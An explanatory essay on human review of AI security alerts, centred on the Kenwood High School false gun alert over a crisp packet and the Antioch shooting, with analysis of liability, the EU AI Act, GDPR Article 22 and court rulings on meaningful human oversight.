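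Responders may know less than any of these people. A patrol officer may hear only one sentence from a dispatcher, which is unlikely to mention that the image was blurred or that the reviewer had doubts. Information about where the warning came from can also be lost. When a principal forwards a picture that software selected, the recipient may mistake it for a second, independent sighting, although it adds nothing to the original alert.

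### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

Taki Allen, 16, was waiting outside the school with three friends for a ride home after football practice, holding a bag of Doritos. The Baltimore Banner, citing the findings of Maryland's Inspector General for Education, reported that Omnilert sent an alert about him at 7:04 p.m. to fifteen people, five from the school system and ten from the county police. By 7:06 three of the people responsible for checking alerts had reviewed and cancelled this one. Baltimore County Public Schools identified them as its executive director of school safety, a school safety manager, and a Maryland Safe Schools facilitator from the county police.

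The principal was among those who receive alerts only for awareness. She opened this one from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. At 7:17 she reported it to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. It was after school hours, so he called the local precinct. Police were dispatched at 7:21, according to the students' complaint. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

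The principal's message was apparently less definite. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, states that she asked the resource officer to involve the police but wrote that the object "might not" be a weapon. If that second-hand account is right, her doubt was lost between the resource officer and the patrol cars within six minutes, without anyone deciding to leave it out.

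Police approached with guns drawn, ordered Allen to his knees, handcuffed him and searched him, but found no weapon. The principal told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and speaking to police, who told her officers had cleared the grounds.

### What the inspector general found

The inspector general examined the case after several complaints and sent the findings to the district in November 2025. Investigators concluded that the software had reacted to the position, angle and movement of Allen's hand, which was near his hip and held an unidentified item that extended slightly beyond his fingers. It had not simply mistaken a blue crisp packet for a gun. Matthews adds that the object's reflectiveness contributed. Omnilert had blamed how the bag was lit and other problems with the image.

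The investigators faulted the design of the notifications because someone who enlarges an image or watches a video on a phone can overlook the text message that cancels the alert. They also found that the district loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News. The district had no part in the calls that followed the principal's report, so nobody there could withdraw it.

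Officials told the investigators that principals and other administrators had attended in-person training before the system went live, but the investigators could not verify this because the district produced no attendance logs. They found that the district had held only a few meetings on the alert system and had given no individual training. UA.News, citing Ars Technica, reports that the principal had received no Omnilert training.

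The district accepted the inspector general's recommendations to review how many people receive alerts, train executive staff and police twice a year, and have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. The app should make a cancellation harder to miss, but it would not help if someone takes a screenshot, because a screenshot doesn't show later changes to the alert's status. Requiring the police to confirm an alert's status with the district's safety office before sending officers would deal with that problem, but it would delay the response when the gun is real.

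The investigators found no evidence of racial bias in the software, reasoning that it does not consider race or gender and responds only to a moving object. But software that never receives a person's race can still produce more false alarms for one group than another, and only a comparison of false alarm rates between groups would show whether it does. The finding also does not cover the people who handled the alert. Allen's grandfather asked whether the principal would have contacted the police about white students, and the published findings do not address that question.

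Two of the inspector general's figures show how few alerts reach the police. Matthews reports that Omnilert's "monitoring system" filtered out 96% of the objects the software first flagged. It is unclear how much of this filtering staff did and how much further software did. Newsweek also produced the article with an AI assistant, so the figure needs checking against the inspector general's own text. Of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required anyone to notify the police. If both figures cover the same alerts, then of every 2,500 objects the software flagged, 100 reached the district and fewer than one required a call to the police.

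The students' lawyers turned the second figure into a claim that more than 99% of alerts were false positives, and The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* attributed that claim to the inspector general. The inspector general's figure covers only how often staff needed the police, and some of the other alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. An alert about a replica pistol is a false alarm because no real gun is present, but the software has not mistaken an everyday object such as a bag of chips for a weapon, and most principals would want to know about the replica. The share of alerts in which a harmless object was mistaken for a gun may still be very high, but establishing it would take a count of what each image showed, which the inspector general's figure doesn't provide.

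### What the students allege

On 17 November 2026 the four students sued Omnilert, Baltimore County, its board of education, the principal, the executive director of school safety and police officers. No court has ruled on their claims. They want damages and an order that stops the district from using Omnilert until it improves its procedures and training.

Their account describes a harsher stop than the district's does. Simpson (2026), in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, reports that at least six police cars and eight officers arrived, and that officers handcuffed and searched all four boys. One officer allegedly told them, "thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem". CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* reports that police detained all four and searched one.

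The students also allege that the software gave the alert a confidence rating of 90%. Such a rating means that nine in ten such images show a gun only if the vendor has checked its scores against footage from school cameras.

Whether the principal knew that the alert had been cancelled bears directly on who is to blame. The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, says that she "overrides the cancellation", as quoted in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, but she told the inspector general that she had not seen it. Overriding it would mean she had decided that the reviewers were wrong, whereas if she missed it, she made no decision about them and the design of the message is part of the explanation. The students say that she later joked about the incident in text messages, which may affect how a jury sees her but is poor evidence of what she knew at 7:17.

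In the other dispute, the students allege that the responding officers had the picture of Allen but did not look at it before drawing their guns. Allen, who says police showed him the picture, told The Baltimore Banner that it "looked like a bag of chips". Omnilert has said that the picture closely resembled a gun, but declined to share it, citing its privacy policy. Without the picture, outsiders cannot tell whether Omnilert's reviewer made a reasonable or a careless mistake, or whether looking at it would have changed what the officers did.

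### Errors that send nobody

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, killed Josselin Corea Escalante, 16, and then killed himself. The school's Omnilert system was operational but raised no alert before the shooting, so nobody had a decision to make like the one at Kenwood. NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company* describes the suit that Antonyous Henin, a student injured in the attack, filed on 1 May 2026 against Omnilert and System Integrations, the company that installed the system.

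A school district spokesperson said after the shooting that the attacker had not been close enough to a camera for an accurate reading. Responsibility for the error therefore depends largely on when the gun was visible, for how long and to which cameras. If it was in plain view but too far away, responsibility depends on whether the vendor told the school about the range limit and whether the installer accounted for it when placing the cameras.

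The two lawsuits put opposing pressures on the vendor. A more sensitive detector might have caught the gun at Antioch, but it would also send more images like Allen's to schools. Omnilert defends sending anything that could be a firearm to trained people by saying that "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". That reasoning holds only if a false alarm does little harm, which requires that a cancelled alert never leads to an armed response.

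Human reviewers can also see a warning and decide not to pass it on. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed such a decision after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. It had identified and banned the attacker's account in June 2025 over violent content and had considered informing the Canadian police. It decided against it because it saw no credible and imminent plan to harm others, which was its test for a referral at the time. The case involved written conversations and a judgement about someone's intentions, so it resembles camera work less than the Antioch case does. A missed escalation reveals little by itself. To judge whether OpenAI's test was too strict, one would need to know how many people its reviewers considered under the same test and how many of them went on to hurt anyone.

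### What each party controlled and knew

After Kenwood, each organisation described its own step as a success. Omnilert said its involvement ended when the district marked the event as resolved and that the system "operated as designed". In CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, the superintendent at the time, Myriam Rogers, said the program had done what it was supposed to do, which was to signal an alert so that humans could take a look. Both statements can be true of the detector and the two reviews and still leave out the notifications, which were also part of the system.

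| Who | What they controlled | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Omnilert (vendor) | The detector, the first human review and its own notifications | That its staff had approved the image and the district had then cancelled the alert |
| School district (deployer) | The list of recipients, the training and the protocol | That few alerts needed the police |
| District reviewers (operators) | The decision to confirm or cancel | That the image showed no threat |
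| Principal | Whether to report the alert herself | The image but, by her account, not the cancellation |
| Resource officer and precinct | Whether to check with the district, and what to tell patrols | The principal's report |
| Patrol officers (responders) | How to approach the students and whether to draw guns | A report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The people who knew that the alert was false had no say in the patrol response, and the responding officers had heard only that someone was armed. But others in the police force knew more. Ten of its members had received the alert, and one of its own people had helped to cancel it. Omnilert says that everyone who received the alert was notified of the cancellation. If so, those ten were also sent word that there was no threat, and somebody at the precinct could have checked with them.

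### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a person who takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the person nearest to a failure takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

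Her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones* covers the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, among other cases. A control room light showed that the system had sent a valve the signal to close. Operators took it to mean that the valve had closed, but it was stuck open, and they received much of the blame. The cancellation at Kenwood has the same weakness, because a record that the system notified every recipient doesn't show that anyone had read the message.

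Eight days after the incident, the Public Justice Center (2025), a Maryland legal advocacy group, called on the district to hold the principal "fully accountable, including termination if warranted". It also called for an independent investigation of the whole chain of decisions and less spending on surveillance, so it did not treat her as the only cause. The district's first corrective steps were mostly reminders and retraining, which implies that the problem was people not following the protocol.

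Part of the record supports Elish's account. The principal had no verifiable training, the cancellation was easy to miss, and the district had chosen to send her alerts it did not want her to act on. She also had little chance to learn from experience. Engel puts the number of false positives at twelve a day across the county. Spread over 165 schools, that is roughly one per school every two weeks, so the central reviewers would see more alerts in two days than a typical principal sees in most of a school year.

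But the principal had control over what she did. Nobody had asked her to confirm the alert, and she chose to contact the resource officer more than ten minutes after the reviewers had cancelled it. The reviewers were the operators in the strict sense, and they were right to cancel the alert, although one of them is now a defendant. Elish's concept concerns blame that exceeds a person's control. By that measure, the principal deserves some blame and the district deserves more, because it decided who received alerts, how they were trained and what they were supposed to do. The resource officer and the precinct also had time to check by making one more phone call.

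No human check came between the detector and the harm at Antioch, and Henin's claims are against the companies. This fits the idea that a human in the chain draws blame away from the vendor, but two lawsuits are too few to prove it, and the Kenwood students are suing Omnilert too. Henin's lawyers allege that after the shooting Omnilert removed phrases such as "unparalleled reliability" from its website and added that the system could produce false alerts and needed human verification to reduce them. Such a warning is more honest than the old advertising, but it also makes the human check part of the product's defence, whoever employs the checkers.

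### Legal routes to compensation

Negligence is the most general legal basis for a claim. A claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused harm. Causation is hard to prove when several people handle the same alert, since each can blame someone who acted later. Omnilert can argue that the cancellation ended its part in the events. The students can reply that a later mistake does not excuse an earlier one if the earlier one made it foreseeable. They can add that a vendor who sends alerts and cancellations as separate text messages should expect somebody to miss a cancellation.

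The district has no attendance logs, so it will find it hard to prove that the training took place, which helps the students' case against it. US law often gives public employees, such as the principal, immunity from claims of ordinary negligence but not of gross negligence, which may be why the students allege both. Which kind of negligence applies to her could depend on whether she overrode the cancellation or overlooked it.

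Civil rights claims concern the stop itself. Under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, police need reasonable suspicion to detain someone briefly, and any force they use must be reasonable. In *United States v. Hensley* (1985), the Supreme Court held that officers may rely on a bulletin from colleagues if those who issued it had grounds for suspicion. Under that rule, what the people who sent the patrol officers to Kenwood knew matters more than what the officers heard. A court would have to decide whether a picture that the force's representative had dismissed could still justify a stop.

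Even an unlawful stop doesn't guarantee compensation. Under federal law, qualified immunity protects individual officers unless they violated clearly established rights, and a local government is liable only if its own policy or custom caused the violation. A standing arrangement that let cancelled alerts reach patrols as live threats looks more like a policy than one officer's failure to look at a picture, which is hard to blame on the county.

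Product liability claims target the vendor. Engel named product liability among the Kenwood claims, according to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*, and it is central to the Antioch suit. In Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026), the litigator Timothy Pastore lists Henin's claims against Omnilert as defective design, failure to warn, negligent misrepresentation and breach of Tennessee's consumer protection law, which allows triple damages. The claim against System Integrations is for ordinary negligence in configuring and positioning the cameras.

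Pastore points out that the failure-to-warn claim could succeed even if the software worked as designed, provided that Omnilert did not properly disclose how much detection depends on distance, lighting and camera placement. Henin would still have to connect the missing warning to his injury, for example by showing that the school would have bought other protection. The school had no traditional metal detectors at the time and installed another company's weapons detection system within days of the shooting. Omnilert's rewritten website may help him less than it seems to, because American rules of evidence generally prevent claimants from using later safety improvements to prove liability, so that companies are not discouraged from making them.

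A contract can settle how the vendor and the deployer share the cost of a successful claim, but it cannot take away the rights of a student who never signed it. It is more useful for setting safeguards before anything goes wrong. Baltimore County has a three-year, $2.6 million contract with Omnilert and, as Matthews reports, allocates $560,000 a year to the company's monitoring service. A customer paying this much for human review can ask for a record of each reviewer's errors, a limit on who receives unconfirmed alerts, and a cancellation that replaces the original picture on every recipient's screen.

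In the European Union, the revised Product Liability Directive makes claims against vendors easier. It expressly treats software as a product and, once member states have written it into national law, covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A vendor also could not reduce what it owes a victim merely because a third party's mistake, such as a careless operator's, contributed to the harm.

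The directive would still be a poor fit for a case like Kenwood in Europe. It compensates for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. Allen's family says that he is in therapy, and a diagnosed condition might qualify. Half an hour in handcuffs, the resulting humiliation, discrimination or a breach of privacy would not qualify by themselves. The victim would also have to persuade a court that the detector was defective, even though its maker openly says that false alarms will sometimes occur and reviewers cancelled this one.

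A case like Antioch would meet the physical injury requirement, but the claimant would still have to show that the public was entitled to expect the system to detect that gun. The directive also mainly targets manufacturers and others in the supply chain. It normally doesn't cover a school or police force that only uses a detector, or an operator who confirms a bad alert. The judgement of a reviewer employed by the vendor probably falls outside it too, because that is a human service and not software. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to help people bring fault-based claims over AI but withdrew it in 2025, so claims against deployers and operators depend largely on each country's own law.

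## What the law requires of the human check

Laws on automated decisions address whether a person must check the machine's output, what that person must be able to do, and when a check that exists on paper does not count as one. A deployer can comply on one of these points and break the law on another, or comply on all three and still harm someone. The review that cancelled the Kenwood High School alert would probably pass most legal tests of a human check, but police still handcuffed a student.

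The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act of 2024 focuses on what operators must be able to do. EU data protection law limits when an organisation may leave a decision to software, and courts and regulators have used it to examine whether people who nominally check decisions actually do so.

### What operators must be able to do

Article 14 of the AI Act covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk. Vendors must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they run. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it in any particular situation, and stop the system.

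For a gun detector, understanding the limits would include knowing how far a weapon can be from a camera before the software misses it. Interpreting an alert correctly would include knowing what a confidence rating of 90% is a percentage of. Every operator can, by definition, disregard an alert by dismissing it, but may not have the power to stop the system. For example, a reviewer can dismiss repeated false alarms from one badly lit entrance, but may need a manager's permission to switch off the detector for that camera.

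The duty is to "enable" operators to do these things "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 sets no target error rate, minimum time per image or limit on alerts per hour. A vendor could try to satisfy the requirement on automation bias with a line of text on the screen, although the labelling experiment by Howard and colleagues casts doubt on such reminders. Article 26 also requires deployers to give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

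The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, which includes matching passers-by against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The reason given in the Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, is the serious consequences of an incorrect match. "Separately" suggests that the second person should do more than countersign, but the article doesn't prohibit them from seeing the first person's answer.

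EU or national law can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. A police force cannot waive the rule itself, and the rest of Article 14 still applies. Still, the exemption weakens the rule where a mistake can deprive someone of their liberty. The police may arrest a person over a wrong match, whereas a shop may ask them to leave.

The best argument for the exemption is that a person on a watchlist may walk away during a second check. This argument is weak for retrospective searches, where investigators often have days, but the exemption covers those too.

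### Which alert systems are high-risk

A system can be high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment under the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I. It can also be high-risk if its intended use appears in Annex III, which covers eight areas. The European Commission interprets both routes in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), but cautions that its examples are not exhaustive.

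A high-risk system remains high-risk when an operator is added. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm that analysed the draft, explains that human involvement cannot change a system's intended purpose. Human involvement matters only for compliance with the rules that follow from the classification.

Annex III covers face matching against a watchlist as remote biometric identification, whether the camera images are searched live or retrospectively. According to the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, biometric identification means establishing who someone is by comparing biometric data, and it is remote when the person takes no active part. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* gives a door sensor that people use knowingly as an example that falls outside this category.

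Article 14 would probably not apply if a European school installed the kind of gun-detection software used at Kenwood. Such software does not compare biometric data or identify anyone, and Annex III does not mention weapons, gunshots or unattended bags, even in its list of police uses. A false alarm from a gun detector can still bring armed officers as quickly as a false face match.

Where a deployer uses such a detector can change the answer. Annex III includes safety components of critical infrastructure. datalawgy, in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, summarises this infrastructure as digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas and other utilities. An intruder detector at a waterworks might qualify because its failure could endanger the public, but the same detector in a school would not, since schools are not on the infrastructure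 list.

The Act also treats software that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data as emotion recognition, which is high-risk. A program that claims to recognise aggression from a person's face or gait could therefore be high-risk, while a program that detects running is not.

Under recital 55 of the Act, components used solely for cybersecurity are not safety components, so most intrusion detection falls outside Annex III. But Annex III also covers software that monitors and evaluates workers, which includes tools that score how individual employees behave.

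| Alert system | Probable status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Face matching against a watchlist, live or retrospective | High-risk | Remote biometric identification |
| Gun, gunshot or unattended bag detection | Usually not high-risk | Identifies nobody and is not a listed use |
| Detection of aggression from face or gait | High-risk if it infers emotion or intention | Emotion recognition |
| Intruder detection at a waterworks | Possibly high-risk | May be a safety component |
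| Detection of attacks on a computer network | Usually not high-risk | Recital on cybersecurity components |
| Scoring of employees' behaviour | Probably high-risk | Monitoring of workers |

Annex III has an exemption for systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only prepare a human assessment, and vendors of alert software might want to claim it. A commentator quoted in ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* points out that a listed system that profiles people can never use the exemption. A company that sells face matching to the police would also find it hard to argue that a wrong match poses no significant risk.

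Article 14 doesn't apply directly to airport screening equipment because EU aviation security law already governs it. The Commission must instead take the Act's requirements into account when it writes technical rules for the equipment.

National law can require a check where the AI Act does not. A 2023 French law authorised software that detects events such as crowd surges and abandoned objects at large gatherings, but limited it to drawing attention to them. The software's output cannot by itself justify a prosecution or a decision about an individual.

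### When the duties begin

Most duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. It gives late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons. The December 2027 date applies to most security alerts and to the two-person rule.

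Many systems will have longer to comply. If a vendor lawfully sells one unit before the start date, later units of the same type and model are exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, but private deployers have no such deadline. A shopping centre could therefore run an old face-matching system without ever having to meet Article 14. How often that happens will depend on whether regulators count routine software updates, such as retraining a model, as significant changes.

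Until then, and for detectors that are not high-risk, a general duty in Article 4 covers operators' training. The July amendments weakened that duty. Vendors and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### When a check counts as no check

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that EU or national law authorises, with tighter limits where the decision relies on biometric identification.

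Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. For a decision to fall outside it, guidelines finalised by European data protection authorities in 2018 require meaningful oversight, not a token gesture, by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. A person who routinely applies the machine's output without any real influence on the result does not meet this standard. If one click by an operator were enough, any deployer could easily avoid Article 22.

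The Court of Justice of the EU held in December 2023, in case C-634/21, that calculating the probability that a person will repay a loan is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on that score in deciding whether to enter into a contract. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a woman in this way, and a bank refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse in almost all cases.

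The Court wanted to close a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, Article 22 would not apply to SCHUFA's scoring, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

An alert resembles a credit score in that one organisation's software produces it and another's staff may act on it. If a stadium's guards exclude nearly everyone whom face-matching software flags, a court could decide that the alert itself was the decision. The person flagged would still have to show a significant effect, which would be easier if they were excluded than if a guard only gave them a second look. SCHUFA calculated scores for its own business, but many vendors only process images on a deployer's instructions, in which case the legal duty would fall mainly on the deployer.

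However, a high confirmation rate is ambiguous evidence. Suppose a precise detector produces 1,000 alerts, of which 990 are correct. A careful operator who confirms 98% of the correct alerts and 20% of the false ones confirms about 972, while a careless operator who confirms 98% of all alerts confirms 980. Their confirmation rates are almost the same, at 97.2% and 98%, but the careful operator stops eight of the ten false alarms and the careless one is likely to stop none. If only ten of the 1,000 alerts were correct, the careful operator would confirm about 208 and the careless one would still confirm 980.

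The SCHUFA reasoning counts against both operators of the precise detector, because the outcome almost always follows the alert. The 2018 guidelines favour the careful operator, who has a real influence on the outcome when an alert is wrong. The Court has not had to choose between these readings in a case about alerts. A deployer would have a much stronger case if it could show how many false alerts its operators catch, which it cannot learn from ordinary confirmation rates.

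The 2026 changes to the AI Act leave Article 22 of the GDPR as it was, and the European Union's text states that the Act does not affect the GDPR except for two provisions unrelated to automated decisions. In November 2025, however, the Commission separately proposed rewriting Article 22. The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of the circumstances that permit them. It would also let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. The proposal keeps the word "solely", so it would not settle how much an operator has to do.

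### Passenger data and the content of the check

In June 2022, the Court of Justice examined a human check in a security system, after a challenge by the Belgian organisation Ligue des droits humains (case C-817/19). EU law requires airlines to send passengers' booking data to national units, which compare it with police databases and with criteria meant to indicate terrorism or serious crime. Staff must individually review each match before passing it on.

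The Court noted that in 2018 and 2019 individual review had found at least five out of six matches to be wrong, which means precision was at most about 17%. Both figures depend on the reviewers' decisions, so they aren't independent measures of the software's errors. Reviewers may have cleared some people who posed a threat, and some of those they passed on were presumably innocent.

Despite this, the Court did not strike the scheme down. It interpreted the law narrowly and held that the system's suitability depended largely on the human review working properly. It then described what the review had to involve:

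- National units must have enough staff and resources to carry it out.
- Reviewers need clear, precise rules and objective criteria for judging whether a match really concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the automated processing discriminates.
- Where the reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities that receive the result must, where appropriate, give preference to the reviewer's conclusion.

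These demands cover parts of the check that Article 14 leaves open. An operator with the power to disregard an alert may still have no agreed standard for when to do so, and two reviewers may decide the same case differently. The preference for the human result also addresses what went wrong at Kenwood.

The Court also ruled out self-learning software that changes its own criteria without human review. It reasoned that staff might be unable to find out why such a program had flagged a passenger, which could make their review pointless. That concern is stronger for booking data than for images. Someone validating a gun alert can look for a gun in the image without knowing how the detector works, but a ticket bought in cash does not show whether its buyer is a smuggler. The judgment binds authorities only in the passenger scheme, but its reasoning draws on the fundamental rights to privacy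 and data protection, so lawyers can use it against other security systems.

### Police decisions in Europe and Britain

Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, a 2016 EU law, governs automated decisions in police work on crime, which the GDPR does not cover. It requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards. The safeguards must include at least the right to have a human intervene. The directive makes no exception for consent, which a suspect is rarely free to refuse.

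The directive uses the same word, "solely", so a court might well apply the SCHUFA reasoning to an officer who acts on nearly every match. That would extend the reasoning further than the shared wording suggests, because SCHUFA concerned a contract, while a police stop has its own legal conditions, which an officer has to consider even when the software has identified the person correctly.

The AI Act allows police to use live face matching in public places only for a few serious purposes. Even then, no decision with an adverse legal effect may be based solely on the system's output. This rule has applied since February 2025. The equivalent rule for retrospective matching takes effect with the other high-risk duties.

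In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The government can make regulations on what counts as meaningful, but the definition itself sets no minimum time, training or rate of disagreement. Under that definition, the involvement of an operator who glances at every image and agrees may or may not count as meaningful.

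The same Act relaxed other limits. It generally permits solely automated decisions, with safeguards, unless they use sensitive data such as biometric data that identifies someone. A parallel set of rules for the police uses the same definition. In some circumstances, for example to avoid obstructing an investigation, a police force can withhold the usual safeguards if a person meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. Because this check comes after the decision, it may be of limited use to someone who has already been arrested.

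The English Court of Appeal also held that a human check was not enough to meet a police force's equality duty. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the force had never properly investigated whether its live face-matching software was biased by race or sex. The lower court had been reassured by the officers who reviewed each match before anyone acted, but the Court of Appeal observed that people make mistakes too, particularly when they identify faces.

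### The United States

No general federal law gives Americans a right to a human check on automated decisions. Under the Constitution, police officers need enough grounds for suspicion to stop or arrest someone, and an operator's confirmation of an alert is at most part of those grounds.

In an April 2025 memorandum, the White House budget office instructed federal agencies to ensure human oversight and suitable training for "high-impact" AI. The memorandum guides agencies and can change with the next administration. It does not bind a county police force or a school district.

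Washington State's 2020 act on face recognition is one of the more specific laws. It requires state and local agencies to ensure "meaningful human review" of decisions with legal effects. The reviewers must be trained and have the authority to change those decisions. The act also bars police from using a match as the sole basis for probable cause, the level of suspicion an arrest requires.

California's privacy regulator has written a fuller definition of human involvement. The person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. But the rule applies to businesses' decisions on matters such as jobs, housing and credit. It might protect an employee dismissed after a security alert, but not someone a guard stops at the door.

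In January 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for shoplifting after software matched his driving licence photograph to a blurred image from a shop. A woman who had watched the shop's video but had not witnessed the theft in person had "confirmed" the match by picking him from a set of photographs. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may not arrest anyone based solely on a face match, or on a photographic line-up that directly follows one.

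The settlement requires a different kind of evidence, which protects people better than comparing the same two faces again. Mobile phone records or an alibi can also be wrong, but their errors don't depend on how similar two people look. Such evidence takes time to collect, so the rule suits an investigation better than an alert about a gun in a corridor.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, a scholar at the University of Michigan, argues that rules of this kind can make matters worse. His *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies. Some restrict solely automated decisions, others require that officials remain free to depart from the software's advice, and others require meaningful human involvement. All of them assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively.

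Green argues that the evidence contradicts this assumption, because people both defer to wrong advice and override good advice. Agencies can also avoid restrictions on solely automated decisions by adding a person who changes nothing. Working conditions do not help either. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Green as saying that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

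His second step is that the rules let a government adopt an unreliable tool it might otherwise have rejected, on the understanding that a person will catch the mistakes. Since the person can't, the public gets the tool's errors along with a false sense of security. With the law's approval, the vendor and the agency can then blame the overseer, who becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

The passenger-data judgment illustrates the reasoning that worries Green. The Court accepted the system because staff would review its matches, even though at least five out of six were wrong. In *Bridges*, by contrast, the Court of Appeal refused to accept human review as a substitute for examining the software.

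### Replies to the objection

The claim that people cannot perform the role is too broad for security alerts. Much of the research behind it concerns predictions that nobody can check when they are made, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. An operator checking a weapon alert can often see that the reported "rifle" is an umbrella. Green's description fits face matching better, because strangers' faces are hard to compare even in clear portraits.

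The argument about legitimacy is harder to answer because it can apply even when the check partly works. A school board might buy a detector that raises a thousand false alarms because a human check stops nine in ten of them. Whether students are better off then depends on the effects of the hundred that get through, and on whether the board would otherwise have bought nothing.

Green proposes institutional oversight in two stages, rather than removing people and letting the software decide. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and show evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public could then review that justification, and the agency could not adopt the system without democratic approval. A school district, for example, would have to show how often reviewers catch false gun alerts under realistic conditions before it signed a contract.

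This puts the burden on the organisation that has the money and chooses the product. But few school districts can run experiments, so they might rely on the vendor's own tests, and a frightened public may approve a weak system after a shooting. Approval can also become outdated when the vendor updates the software. Somebody still has to look at each alert after a detector is approved, so institutional oversight cannot replace standards for operators.

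*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) proposes four conditions for an individual's oversight to be effective: enough power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control, and the right intentions. Kenwood's reviewers had the information but, once the alert had gone to others, too little power over the outcome. A tired operator at the end of a shift may have the power but lack the self-control to keep attending to the task. The conditions help to locate a failure, but the paper doesn't provide a way to measure how much of each is enough.

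The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, published a paper on human oversight of automated decision-making in September 2025. The paper questions common assumptions about oversight, including that having a person present is enough, and warns that a nominal overseer can create false confidence and take the blame for a badly designed system. Its recommendations concern the organisation as well as the operator, and include realistic workloads, interfaces that support disagreement and real authority to intervene. The paper is guidance, so ignoring it does not in itself break the law.

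The AI Act contains a modest version of Green's first stage. Before first using certain high-risk systems, public bodies and some private deployers must assess the effects on fundamental rights, and the assessment must describe how humans will oversee the system. They do not have to show that the oversight catches errors, and no public vote follows.

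## Logs, test alerts and audits

A deployer that wants to show how many errors its operators catch needs to know what each operator saw and did, and whether the decision was right. A log, which records a system's events and its users' actions, can show what the operator saw and did. To find out whether the decision was right, the deployer needs information from outside the operator's queue, which can come from alerts with known answers, a second review of dismissed alerts, or reports from the people who went to the scene.

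### What a log must hold

Suppose that a gun detector at a railway station flags a man on a platform, an operator confirms the alert, and guards stop a photographer with a tripod. A complete record of this hypothetical alert might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Detector version | 4.2 |
| Threshold | 0.60, lowered from 0.75 a week earlier |
| Score | 0.63 |
| Material shown | One cropped still; a ten-second clip was available but not opened |
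| Operator | No. 27, in the ninth hour of a shift |
| Time taken | 4 seconds, from 14:02:10 to 14:02:14 |
| Decision and reason | Confirmed: "long barrel at shoulder height" |
| Recipients | Police control room and two guards, at 14:02:15 |
| Cancellation | Supervisor cancelled at 14:04:40; police opened the message, guards did not |
| Outcome | Guards stopped the man at 14:06, found a tripod and released him at 14:20 |

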